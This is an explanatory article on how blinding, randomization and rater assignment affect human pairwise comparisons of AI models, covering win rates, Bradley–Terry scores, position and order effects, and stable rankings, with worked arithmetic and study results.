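# Blinding and Randomization of Human Raters in Model Comparison Studies

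## What a human comparison of two models measures

Blinding and randomization are two precautions that researchers take when they ask people to judge which of two AI models is better. Blinding keeps the judges, called raters, from knowing which model produced which output. Randomization uses chance to determine where an output appears on the screen, the order in which a rater sees the items, or which rater gets which item. These precautions matter because people do not always judge outputs on quality alone. Much of what companies and the press report about AI models rests on such judgements, including claims that one chatbot beats another or that a model's spreadsheets are now as good as an accountant's.

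Human raters usually compare models in pairs. A rater sees two outputs for the same prompt (the request that both models received) and picks the better one or declares a tie. Psychologists have worked with such choices since the 1920s, and they are more practical than marks out of ten. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses them because it is hard to get a large crowd of strangers to apply the same grading scale.

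Rating scales also drift as raters' standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Raters had become stricter without changing their minds about which model was better. A pairwise comparison measures only how often these raters prefer one model to the other on these prompts, so a model can win by a wide margin even when both are poor.

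### From prompt to vote

The votes in that study come from Chatbot Arena, a public website with a typical procedure. A visitor types a prompt, and the site draws two models, sends the prompt to both and displays their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The visitor reads the answers, continues the conversation if they are not enough to decide, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. As of November 2026, the site, now called Arena, still followed this rule, according to its *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Visitors can also compare models whose names they know, but those votes do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Across 1.8 million blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024, Chen and colleagues counted 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad", so raters declined to name a winner in more than a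 third of votes.

Other researchers change nearly every one of these steps. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, gave models 220 fixed tasks, and experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled files, some from a model and some from a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) put the comparison inside a programmer's code editor. Two code suggestions appear one above the other, and the programmer accepts the top one with Tab or the bottom one with Shift+Tab. The median vote took seven seconds.

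A comparison can offer raters more options than A, B or tie. NVIDIA gives them five grades, from a strong preference for one output to a strong preference for the other, plus buttons for rejecting both or skipping the pair. The question raters are asked also affects how often they declare a tie. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the research-recruitment company Prolific, on which raters talk to two models at once for at least three turns before they vote. Raters declared a tie 10% of the time when asked for an overall winner and 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety.

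The result of a human comparison also depends on the prompts. OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models in July 2026 with strong benchmark results in coding and security, but HUMAINE's raters placed them 27th (Terra), 36th (Luna) and 38th (Sol) out of 54. Bhatia (2026), in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, points out that fewer than 3% of the conversations on the board ask for technical help, so most raters never tested the models on what they did best.

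### Win rates

A single vote is weak evidence of which model is better, because raters often disagree. In GDPval, two experts agreed on only 71% of verdicts, even with an hour or more for each comparison. Researchers therefore combine many votes, most simply into a win rate, which is the share of comparisons a model wins, with ties counted as half.

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) ÷ comparisons

Suppose raters compare model X with model Y 100 times, and X wins 45, loses 35 and ties 20. If each tie counts as half a win, X's win rate is 55% and Y's is 45%. Two equal models would score 50% each.

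Published figures do not always follow this convention. Leaving out the ties gives X 45 wins in 80, or 56%. Counting every tie as a success gives X 65%, which *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) calls the win-tie rate. Patwardhan and colleagues use the same count for their headline result, in which 47.6% of the files from Claude Opus 4.1, their best performer, were as good as the human professional's or better. Two equal systems that tie a fifth of the time each have a win-tie rate of 60%, so the model was further from a draw than the gap between 47.6% and 50%, by an amount that depends on the number of ties. A "both are bad" vote also names no winner, and researchers have to state whether they treat it as a tie or drop it.

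### From win rates to a ranking

With dozens of models, many pairs meet rarely and some never do. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns many pairwise results into one strength score per system. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = a ÷ (a + b)

If models A, B and C have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, A beats B in three comparisons out of five (60%), B beats C in two out of three (67%), and A beats C in three out of four (75%). In practice, analysts start with the votes and look for the strengths that make those votes most likely. They can then estimate a match-up that no rater has judged. If raters prefer A to B at odds of 3 to 2, and B to C at 2 to 1, the odds multiply to 3 to 1, so A should beat C 75% of the time.

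Chiang and colleagues write the same model with the logarithms of the strengths, so that only the difference between two scores matters:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Leaderboards usually rescale these scores to resemble chess ratings. Chen and colleagues explain that a 400-point gap on this scale means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated model. A's 60% against B corresponds to a gap of about 70 points.

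The plain formula doesn't account for ties, so Petrova and colleagues use an extension with an extra term for how readily raters declare one. Leaderboard percentages often come from such a statistical model and differ from raw counts. Bhatia's "fitted" figures have Terra beating Luna 57% of the time and Sol 61%. The ratio of those odds implies that Luna should beat Sol in roughly 54% of comparisons, but with about 1,100 comparisons per model, Bhatia treats the two as tied. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before listing a model and reweights the votes so that a model gains nothing from appearing more often.

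The formula assumes that the models' strengths lie on a single scale. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths will reproduce their votes. The formula also treats each vote as evidence about the models, so anything else that influenced a vote, such as a model's name or a response's position on the screen, can affect the estimated strengths.

### Position, order, names and people

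A position effect is a change in preference caused by where an output appears in a comparison (left or right, top or bottom, first or second heard), as when a rater favours whichever output is on the left. An order effect is a change in judgement caused by what the rater judged earlier in the session, as when a rater marks down an average answer because the previous six were superb. The word "first" can be confusing because it can describe either a recording's position within a pair or a pair's order in the session.

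Researchers can deal with position by tossing a coin for each comparison or by counterbalancing, which means showing every arrangement equally often. In 100 comparisons, counterbalancing puts X on the left exactly 50 times, while a coin might put it there 58 times. Neither method stops raters from favoring a position. Chi and colleagues shuffled their two code suggestions, which gave each model an equal chance at the top place, but programmers still accepted the top suggestion 86% of the time.

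Randomizing placement doesn't hide which model produced an output, because a rater can read a model's name on either side of the screen. Researchers can also remove every name and still show the new model on the left each time. *Joules-to-GDP*, which uses a language model as the judge instead of people, masks identities and balances positions as two separate safeguards. Removing labels may not be enough to blind raters. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the model names from their filenames, but xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name in the work it submitted.

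The rater pool, the group from which a study draws its raters, determines whose preferences the study measures. Blinding and randomization don't change this. Chiang and colleagues expected their visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. Patwardhan and colleagues wanted people from the occupation in question. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain by age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to match the census. Raters from these pools could prefer different models even if blinding were perfect.

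### Bias and attenuation

Suppose two models, X and Y, produce equally good outputs, but raters pick the left-hand output 55% of the time. If X's output always appears on the left, X scores 55% and looks like the better model. If the sides are randomized, X gets 55% of the votes when it is on the left and 45% when it is on the right, which averages to 50%, the correct result for two equally good models.

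The 55% is a case of bias, an error that moves the result in one direction. Collecting more votes would not correct it and would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong figure. The error is also not small for a leaderboard, since 55% corresponds to about 35 points on the chess-style scale. In the sample ranking of 2025 models in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's description of its ranking software, the first model leads the second by 26 points, and the second leads the tenth by 37.

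Now suppose X is better, and attentive raters choose it 70% of the time. Suppose also that the lean to the left comes from careless raters, who cast one vote in ten and always choose the left-hand output. If the sides are randomized, the careless votes split evenly between the two models, and X scores 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%. X still wins, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 20 points to 18. If half of all votes were careless, X would score 60%. This effect is called attenuation: a measured difference shrinks towards zero because some choices do not depend on quality.

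Attenuation cannot reverse the order of the two models as long as the careless votes fall evenly on both, but bias can. If attentive raters had preferred X by only 52% to 48%, and the careless 10% of votes had all gone to the response on the left, a study that always showed X on the right would have given it 0.9 × 52%, or about 47%, and Y would have come out ahead.

Even when sides are randomized, raters' preference for the left-hand response can still pull the measured win rate toward 50%. The size of this effect depends on why they favor the left. If position only decides close calls, the effect is very small. Suppose the Bradley–Terry formula includes a constant left-hand advantage, just large enough that the left-hand response wins 55% of comparisons between equal models. With random sides, X's win rate then falls only from 70% to 69.8%.

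Chiang and colleagues report results that look like attenuation. They asked graduate students to re-judge a sample of the website's comparisons, blind and with time to check facts. Visitors had preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13B 81% of the time, while the two students preferred it 89% and 87% of the time, so the visitors' votes showed the same winner but a smaller gap. The visitors also agreed with the students less often than the two students agreed with each other. Chiang and colleagues put this difference at 5 to 10 percentage points and attribute most of it to visitors' mistakes and overlooked factual errors. Fact-checking may also have changed what the students valued in an answer, so carelessness may not explain the whole difference.

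### A perfect study with the wrong raters

In a hypothetical study, blinding and placement are both perfect. The outputs are unlabeled, raters can't guess from the wording which model wrote which, and each output's side is chosen at random. However, all the raters work for the company that built one of the two models, and that model wins 60% of 5,000 comparisons.

Suppose a company's employees compare its model with a rival's in a blinded study with randomized placement, and their 5,000 votes favour their own company's model. Loyalty cannot explain the result, because raters who cannot tell which model is theirs cannot favour it for that reason. Randomization rules out placement, and with 5,000 votes chance is an unlikely explanation. The result shows that these employees preferred the model's outputs, but not that other people would. The employees may have spent years agreeing on what a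 good answer looks like (short, perhaps, with the caveats at the end) and then built a model that writes that way. They would vote for its outputs honestly, without recognizing them. Employees of the rival company might prefer their own model by just as much under identical conditions, and both results would be accurate for the employees who voted.

Whether other raters would agree with the result depends on how the two models' outputs differ. If the losing model's code crashes or its sums are wrong, most people who check will probably reach the same verdict. If tone or length decided the votes, collecting more votes from the company's own employees won't show whether outsiders agree, so the company will have to show the same pairs of outputs to people it doesn't employ.

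## Position effects within a comparison

Researchers measure position effects in three main ways, and the same raters can look impartial by one measure and biased by another. The simplest measure is the first-position share, which is the share of votes, excluding ties, that went to the output on the left, on top or heard first. If each model appears equally often in each position, raters who ignore position will split their votes evenly between the positions.

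A first-position share of 50% doesn't prove that raters ignored position. If half of them always pick the left-hand output and half always pick the right-hand one, the two habits cancel out. The measure also depends on how the researchers placed the outputs. If they usually put the stronger model on the right, the right-hand output will win more often even if raters ignore position.

The unchanged-verdict rate is how often a rater picks the same output again when researchers show a pair a second time with the positions swapped. Someone who always picks the left-hand output changes the verdict on every pair, as does someone who always picks the right-hand one, so their opposite habits don't cancel out. But people also change their verdicts for reasons unrelated to position, such as being distracted or finding the two outputs almost equally good.

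Suppose two raters, A and B, each judge a pair of outputs twice, once in each order, and each rater's two verdicts are independent. Rater A picks the better output 90% of the time in either position, so A's verdicts match with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Rater B picks the better output 98% of the time when it comes first and 82% of the time when it comes second, so B's verdicts match with probability 0.98 × 0.82 + 0.02 × 0.18 = 81%. The match rates are almost identical, though only B has a position effect.

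Researchers can estimate ordinary inconsistency by showing some pairs twice without swapping them. In this example, those repeats would barely help, because the leaning rater would give the same verdict 83% of the time without a swap and 81% with one. The unchanged-verdict rate reliably detects only strong leans.

The position-decided share is the share of swapped pairs in which the same position won both times, counted separately for each position. The even-handed rater picks whichever output is shown first both times in 9% of pairs, and whichever is shown second both times in another 9%. For the leaning rater, the figures are about 18% and 2%. Ordinary inconsistency adds equally to both figures, so the difference between them shows the lean. One figure alone is weak evidence of a lean, because a rater who tossed a coin for every vote would score 25% for each position.

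### How human raters behaved

The largest position effect was in Copilot Arena, where 86% of votes went to the top code suggestion. Over three months, Chi and colleagues served programmers 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 people. Programmers could ignore both suggestions and keep typing. Speed can't explain the preference for the top suggestion, because both appeared only when the slower model had finished.

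Chi and colleagues checked whether programmers were pressing Tab, the key for the top suggestion, by reflex. The median vote took six seconds for the top suggestion and nine for the bottom one, so they concluded that choosing the top was not automatic. Six seconds is too long for a reflex, but a programmer could spend that time reading only the top suggestion, finding it good enough and accepting it.

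The same study also found that programmers took longer to choose the bottom suggestion when the two suggestions were very similar, as people would if they were looking for the difference. Similarity did not slow them when they chose the top suggestion, so many of those votes probably involved little comparison.

Older studies of slower, paid rating work found much smaller effects, if any. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected judgements for training NVIDIA's models. Raters scored two responses separately, then said which was better and by how much. They could not declare a tie. At least three people judged nearly every pair, and the researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts. Response 2 came out ahead in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%. Response 2 won 53% of the pairs that did not average to zero.

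Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Raters may have favored the response they read last, or the stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often. The separate helpfulness scores don't show which is correct. Response 2 also got the higher score more often (39.3% of pairs against 33.9%), but raters had both responses in front of them when they gave the scores, so either explanation would produce that result. Random placement would have ruled out the second explanation.

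A newer result points the other way, but it has the same uncertainty. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had people compare responses in seven languages on five criteria. Excluding ties, raters preferred response A in 58% to 64% of judgements on every criterion except safety. That would measure a position effect only if the stronger models were no more likely to supply response A than response B.

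*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models in ten Indian languages, with each model supplying response A and response B equally often. Native speakers judged the pairs on their phones without seeing the models' names and recorded a spoken reason for each choice, taking about five minutes per item. The researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the responses swapped, and on average more than 90% of the verdicts stayed the same. They concluded that position bias was very low.

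The unchanged-verdict rate is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. Each verdict was the majority vote of three raters, which hides individual inconsistency and can also hide a lean. Three raters identical to the leaning rater described above, voting independently, would keep their majority verdict on 91% of swapped pairs. The overall distribution of votes is better evidence, and Watts and colleagues saw no particular lean towards A or B in it. With balanced placement, that rules out a large shared lean, though raters with opposite leans could still have cancelled each other out.

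Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, directly tested how answer order affected the choices of 75 crowd workers. For each of 25 questions, three workers judged 15 pairs of answers in both orders, 30 comparisons in all. They clicked one button to reveal System A's answer, then another to reveal System B's, and had to pick a winner. On average, a worker chose the same position both times in 20% of pairs.

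That 20% is the higher of the figures for the two positions, and Koo and colleagues don't report the lower one for people. If the lower figure was also close to 20%, the workers favored neither position but were inconsistent, picking the same answer about 72% of the time regardless of order. If it was close to zero, their votes split about 60–40 between the positions. The result is therefore consistent with anything from no position effect to a substantial one. The workers also saw both versions of each pair in the same task, so some may have remembered their earlier choice.

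The clearest recent evidence comes from *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), which found a recency effect: responses presented second scored 2.61 points higher on a scale from 1 to 100 (95% confidence interval about 0.6 to 4.7). Some participants read 100 pairs of chatbot responses, and others heard them in a synthetic voice. Both groups got the responses one after the other, in counterbalanced order, and rated each on a slider that hid the number. The researchers had 94 participants after excluding people who failed an attention check.

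The position effect didn't differ measurably between text and audio, so it seems to come from presenting responses one after the other rather than from speech itself. At 2.61 points, the shift is also small compared with most differences between responses and would decide only close comparisons. When raters chose a winner, their ratings of the two responses differed by an average of 27.9 points for listeners and 41.7 points for readers. When they declared a tie, the ratings still differed by three or four points.

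### Why the effects differ in size

Broukhim and colleagues isolated the effect of hearing responses instead of reading them, but none of these studies isolated the effort of choosing, the interface, how the outputs were displayed or the closeness of the pair, so any explanation of the spread is partly guesswork. The most obvious difference is effort. Watts and colleagues paid people to compare two answers, and each item took minutes. A programmer using Copilot Arena wants to get on with the code, and if the top suggestion works, reading the other one takes time and brings little benefit.

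Copilot Arena's interface also made the top suggestion easier to accept. Programmers could accept it with Tab, the usual key in ordinary coding assistants, which show one suggestion at a time. To accept the bottom suggestion, they had to learn a two-key combination. This made the top suggestion the default in practice, even though the model that supplied it was chosen at random.

Raters may favor the first response when two are shown together and the second when they are presented one after the other. People who see two suggestions at once can start at the top and stop early, which helps the first one. Broukhim and colleagues made listeners play each clip to the end the first time, so nobody could skip the second response, which was also fresher in memory when they finished. Listeners could replay the clips, and in 23% of audio trials they went back to the first one after hearing the second.

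Position can also affect verdicts more when two outputs are nearly equal. Of the 5.1-point gap that Wang and colleagues found, 3.7 points came from verdicts of "slightly better". Code suggestions are often very similar. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a sample of Copilot Arena votes in which the median pair differed by five line edits, compared with 123 for the code in a sample of chat answers. The models in PARIKSHA, by contrast, ranged from Llama-2 7B, which was near the bottom in every language, to GPT-4o, so many of those choices must have been easy. Raters who compare two leading models today may face closer pairs, and the low position effects from 2024 may not apply to them.

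Language models used as judges in place of people also show position effects, which are easier to measure because a model can judge a pair in both orders without remembering its first verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve such judges. On average, the judges chose whichever response came first in both orders in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%, while 64.8% of verdicts stayed the same when the order changed. Individual judges varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, chose the first response both times in 45.7% of comparisons, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 2.2%. GPT-5 leaned slightly towards the second response. Qwen3-32B had almost no lean but still changed about a third of its verdicts, so its first-position share alone would overstate its reliability. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may behave differently.

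### The cost that remains after randomization

Random placement kept the programmers' lean towards the top from favoring any one model, but it couldn't prevent attenuation. Suppose a share q of votes always goes to the top suggestion, whatever it contains, and the other votes depend only on quality. Each model is on top half the time, so those other votes split evenly between the two positions:

0.86 = q + (1 − q) ÷ 2, so q = 0.72

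On this account, 72% of the votes say nothing about the models. Now take a model that attentive programmers prefer to its rival 60% of the time. Its measured win rate is

0.28 × 60% + 0.72 × 50% = 52.8%

The model still wins, but its win rate falls from 60% to 52.8%, so its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 2.8. The number of votes needed to detect a lead is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the smaller lead takes about 13 times as many votes, or (10 ÷ 2.8)². By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference), detecting a 60% win rate takes about 200 votes, and detecting a 52.8% rate takes about 2,500. Copilot Arena's 11,604 votes average roughly 260 for each of its 45 pairs of models.

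The calculation assumes that each vote is either careless or fully attentive. Programmers might instead weigh quality every time but give the top suggestion a constant advantage. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this with one extra number, called a position term:

P(top beats bottom) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of top − score of bottom + advantage))

If the top suggestion wins 86% of the time between equal models, being on top multiplies a suggestion's odds of winning by 0.86 ÷ 0.14, or about 6.1. A model that programmers would prefer 60% of the time without a position effect has odds of 1.5 to 1. With the effect, it wins 90.2% of the time on top (odds of about 9.2 to 1) and 19.6% on the bottom (about 0.24 to 1). The average is 54.9%, so the model's lead shrinks by about half instead of by nearly three-quarters.

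The two models differ because an always-top vote doesn't depend on quality, while a good enough suggestion can overcome a constant advantage. They differ most when one suggestion is much worse. Suppose attentive programmers would choose the worse suggestion only 5% of the time. If 72% of votes always go to the top, that suggestion will still win 73% of the time when it is on top. With a constant advantage, it will win only 24% of the time. Researchers who record positions, as Chi and colleagues did, can check which model fits lopsided pairs better, though real programmers probably do some of both.

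The choice of correction affects how far apart the models seem to be. Chi and colleagues' published scores put the best and worst of their ten models 0.22 apart, so by their formula the best would beat the worst in only about 55% of votes. Correcting for votes that always go to the response on top raises that to about 70%, while correcting instead for a constant position advantage raises it to about 61%. The best model stays ahead in either case.

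### What the fixes do

The table shows what happens to a true win rate of 60% under three ways of analyzing the votes. All three assume that positions are random and that about 86% of votes go to the top position.

| Analysis | If 72% of votes always go to the top | If the top has a constant advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain win rate | 52.8% | 54.9% |
| Bradley–Terry model with a position term | 55.9% | 60.0% |
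| Votes for the bottom suggestion only | 60.0% | 66.7% |

All six figures come from the model's win rate when its response appears on top and its win rate when its response appears on the bottom. If researchers publish both rates, readers can apply whichever correction they find more plausible.

Besides leaving the gap too small, randomizing positions can leave a chance imbalance. Copilot Arena's models received about 2,300 votes each on average, and with that many random placements a model could easily be on top 51% of the time. If the top position always gets 72% of votes, the extra percentage point adds about 0.03 to the model's score. Several adjacent models in the ranking are 0.01 apart or less, so chance placement could change their order. Counterbalancing would prevent this, and a position term would correct for much of it.

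Raters can judge each pair twice, once in each order. Each pair then serves as its own control, and a rater who always picks the same position gives each model one win. But averaging the two verdicts shrinks the win rate toward 50% just as counterbalancing does, and it requires a second judgement. Some researchers drop the pairs on which the verdict changed, which can exaggerate the gap between models even when there is no position effect. If a rater wavers and picks X 60% of the time on each showing, X wins both times in 36% of pairs and Y in 16%, so X wins 69% of the pairs that remain.

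Human raters may also remember their earlier answer to a comparison and repeat it to seem consistent. In a live product, users don't want to choose between the same pieces of code twice.

Adding a **position term** to the model needs no extra votes, only a record of where each output appeared. It also removes noise, because position predicts so many of the votes. In the always-top example, detecting the difference would take about 1,200 votes instead of 2,500. Chi and colleagues fitted their ranking without a position term, although they separately corrected for the length and speed of the suggestions.

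A single position term assumes the same advantage for every rater and every pair. If many votes are careless, the term corrects too little, and the 60% win rate comes out as 55.9%. A model could instead give each rater a separate term, but it would need many votes from each person.

**Excluding raters with a side preference.** If a minority of raters always pick the same side, removing them would restore most of the gap, but they are hard to identify. Copilot Arena's users cast an average of about seven votes each. If researchers excluded anyone who chose the top suggestion at least six times out of seven, a programmer who ignores position would have about a 6% chance of being excluded, while one who picks the top 86% of the time would have about a 26% chance of being kept.

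An overall share of 86% could also arise either because some programmers always choose the top or because all of them lean towards it. If they all lean towards it, the rule will remove most of the sample, and the effect will remain in the votes that are left. The people who pass may also be more patient or more experienced than the rest. Researchers should at least set the threshold before they see which model it helps.

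**Keeping only votes for the second option.** Mittal and colleagues applied this filter to Copilot Arena's data because they wanted human choices against which to test language models as judges, and worried that programmers who accepted the first suggestion had never looked properly at the second. If 72% of votes always go to the top suggestion, every vote for the bottom one comes from someone who was paying attention, and the filter recovers the 60% win rate. It discards 86% of the votes, but most of those were noise. Detecting the difference would take about 1,400 votes before filtering, fewer than the 2,500 needed with the plain win rate.

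The objection is that the filter selects votes by their outcome. If programmers read both suggestions but favor the top one, the bottom one wins only when they like it enough to overcome that advantage. The filter therefore removes narrow preferences and keeps strong ones, which favors the better model. Its win rate then comes out as 66.7%, which is 6.7 points too high, while the plain figure of 54.9% is only 5.1 points too low. An analyst can't detect this error from the remaining votes, because the bottom suggestion won all of them.

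Mittal and colleagues have some evidence that the votes they kept were careful. The majority of a group of annotators agreed with the programmer's choice on 83% of code completions, compared with 70% of chat answers and 67% of edits to existing code. For those two tasks, the researchers had not kept only second-option votes. The comparison is only suggestive because it used 30 examples of each kind and the tasks differ in difficulty. A more direct test would ask the same annotators to judge completions where the programmer had accepted the top suggestion. Much lower agreement with those choices would support the view that many top votes were careless.

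## Order effects and the assignment of raters to items

Swapping the positions of two outputs on the screen doesn't remove the influence of items the rater read earlier. One such influence is the contrast effect, in which an item pushes the judgement of the next in the opposite direction. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who scored how subjective texts were. After several highly subjective texts in a row, the annotator tended to give the next ones lower scores than they might have received after more objective texts. The opposite error is assimilation, in which a rater starts from the last score and doesn't move far enough from it. For example, an answer worth 70 gets 75 after a 90 and 65 after a 40.

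Other order effects build up slowly. A rater's standards can drift, so that an answer that would have scored 80 on Monday scores 70 on Friday, after a week of better answers. A tired rater may stop checking the sums in a long answer and judge it by its opening paragraph. Practice also changes judgements. After catching one invented citation, raters may look up the citations in every later answer, though they did not do so for earlier ones.

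Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, measured how the previous item affected scores for machine translations. At least 15 crowd workers scored each batch of 100 sentences on a 100-point slider. The researchers then predicted each score from the average score that good workers gave the same translation and the score that the worker had given the previous item. Without an order effect, the previous score would not have improved the prediction. Among the best workers, a previous score one standard deviation higher was associated with a current score 0.03 standard deviations higher, a shift toward the previous score called assimilation. Among workers who failed the quality checks, the figure was 0.19. The best workers' figure fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last.

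These order effects are small, but every worker saw a batch in the same order, so they tended to make the same errors. A single worker scored a translation 0.18 standard deviations higher when it followed a good one than when it followed a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced that difference only to 0.12. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order so that the errors average out. They didn't expect the effect to change the ranking of systems in their data, because chance determined whether each system's translations followed good or bad ones.

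### Why scores suffer more than choices

A rater's score depends on the output and on how lenient the rater is at that moment:

score = quality of the output + rater's current leniency

If a rater judges two outputs together, the rater's leniency affects both scores equally and doesn't change the difference between them. On a stricter day, the rater might give 70 and 65 instead of 80 and 75, but the same output wins. Chatbot Arena's voters compare outputs side by side, so they could grow stricter and still prefer the same models. If a rater instead scores one output in the morning and the other in the afternoon, any shift in leniency between the two sessions changes the difference.

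Pairwise votes also have order effects. Fatigue can shrink the measured difference between models, and raters may avoid giving the same answer twice in a row. Mathur and colleagues analyzed a task in which workers said whether one sentence followed from another. Among workers who were at least 60% accurate, having just answered "true" lowered the odds of another "true" by about 16%. A contrast effect could explain this, and so could the gambler's fallacy, the belief that even a short run of answers should look balanced. A rater who has picked the left-hand output four times may feel that the right-hand one is due. Randomizing which model appears on which side keeps this tendency from favoring either model.

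Comparing outputs in pairs can't correct for changes in a rater's preferences over time. If reading fifty long answers makes a rater prefer short ones, the model that writes shorter answers gains an advantage in the next pair.

### A strict rater with too much of system A

Raters also differ in leniency, so it matters who scores which outputs. Suppose two raters each score ten outputs. Both think system A is four points better than system B, but one rater is stricter by ten points and happens to receive mostly A's outputs. A's average score can then be lower than B's, even though both raters think A is better.

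| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rater | 74 (8 outputs) | 70 (2 outputs) |
| Lenient rater | 84 (2 outputs) | 80 (8 outputs) |
| Average of all the scores | 76 | 78 |
| Average if each rater scores five of each | 79 | 75 |

B comes out two points ahead although neither rater prefers it, a bias that more outputs in the same proportions wouldn't remove.

In a nested design, different raters score different systems, so nobody can tell whether a system scored well because it is good or because its raters were lenient. In a crossed design, the same rater judges every system's output for a given prompt, so each rater's leniency affects all the systems equally. However, each rater has to read more per prompt, and a rater who scores the outputs one at a time has to see them in some order.

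A Latin square can balance the order in which raters see the systems. For three systems, one rater sees them in the order ABC, another in the order BCA, and a third in the order CAB. Each system then appears once in each position, which spreads the effects of fatigue and practice evenly. But B follows A twice and never follows C, so contrast with the previous item could still favor one system. With four systems, the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB solve this problem because each system follows every other exactly once. Such squares become awkward with dozens of systems, and shuffling the order separately for each rater achieves nearly the same balance in a large study.

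### Which assignments gave the same ranking twice

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested several of these choices at Google, asking how often a study would produce the same ranking if repeated. Their measure, the stable ranking probability, is the share of paired runs in which every statistically significant difference in one run points the same way in the other.

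The team collected nearly 140,000 ratings from professional translators, with three translators for each document, and sampled from these ratings to simulate many studies. The ratings covered 15 sources of English–German translations and 13 of English–Chinese, including a human translation in each set. Translators saw one translation at a time and marked its errors, and a formula converted those errors into a score.

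Crossing, in which one rater judges every system's translation of a document, made the largest difference. It made stability about twice as high for English–German as unconstrained assignment did. Giving each rater one output from every system, but possibly from different documents, also helped a great deal, though generally less than full crossing. Raters must therefore differ in how they react to particular documents as well as in how strict they are overall. A nested design would presumably have done worse than any of these, since even the unconstrained assignments mixed the systems among raters by chance.

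Giving raters equal shares of the work produced more stable rankings for English–German, but giving most of it to a few raters worked better for English–Chinese. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, together with training to make raters more alike. They attribute the English–Chinese result to raters who agreed well on the overall ranking but poorly on single documents, so each rater had to see many documents before the ranking stabilized. Because only one language pair supports each approach, the recommendation rests more on this explanation than on the data.

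Researchers can also try to correct for strictness afterwards. The usual method is z-score normalization:

normalized score = (score − rater's average) ÷ standard deviation of the rater's scores

This gave the most stable rankings, but the gain was modest in a well-designed study and large only when the assignments were poor. The example in the table shows why it can't fully replace good assignment. Subtracting each rater's average restores A's lead, but at 2.6 points instead of 4, because the strict rater's average consists mostly of A's scores. In a nested design, it would set every system's average to zero, erasing the differences between them.

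A system's normalized score also depends on which other systems its raters scored. A rater who is assigned many outputs from a terrible system has a low average, so normalization raises the scores of everything else that rater judged. *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) simulated evaluations from real translation data and found that including very good or very bad systems could change the rankings. Another way to measure strictness is a calibration set, a batch of items that several raters all score. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) used calibration sets to study how annotators vary.

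On a fixed budget, rating many documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. A ranking needs only a dependable average over many responses. Broukhim and colleagues calculated that it takes about nine raters to score a chatbot response with good or nearly good reliability, but they wanted a dependable score for each response.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. If the translators in a pool share a dislike of informal wording, they will give lower ratings to the systems that use it in every run.

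### Judging outputs side by side

A rater who sees only one output has to remember what a good one looks like. In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) found that crowd workers judged model-generated text better when human-written text appeared next to it, because the human text helped them calibrate their ratings. Scores from studies with and without such a text therefore aren't comparable.

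Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested how much direct comparison helps professional translators evaluate translations. They chose five pairs of systems of similar quality for each of two language pairs. The same three translators judged each translation in three ways. They marked errors in the translation on its own, marked errors in it and a competing translation shown side by side, and chose the better of the two side by side without marking errors. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

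| | Alone, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked in both translations, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared errors marked in both translations, English–German | 45% | 79% | – |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
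| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per translation | baseline | about 20% more | about 60% less |

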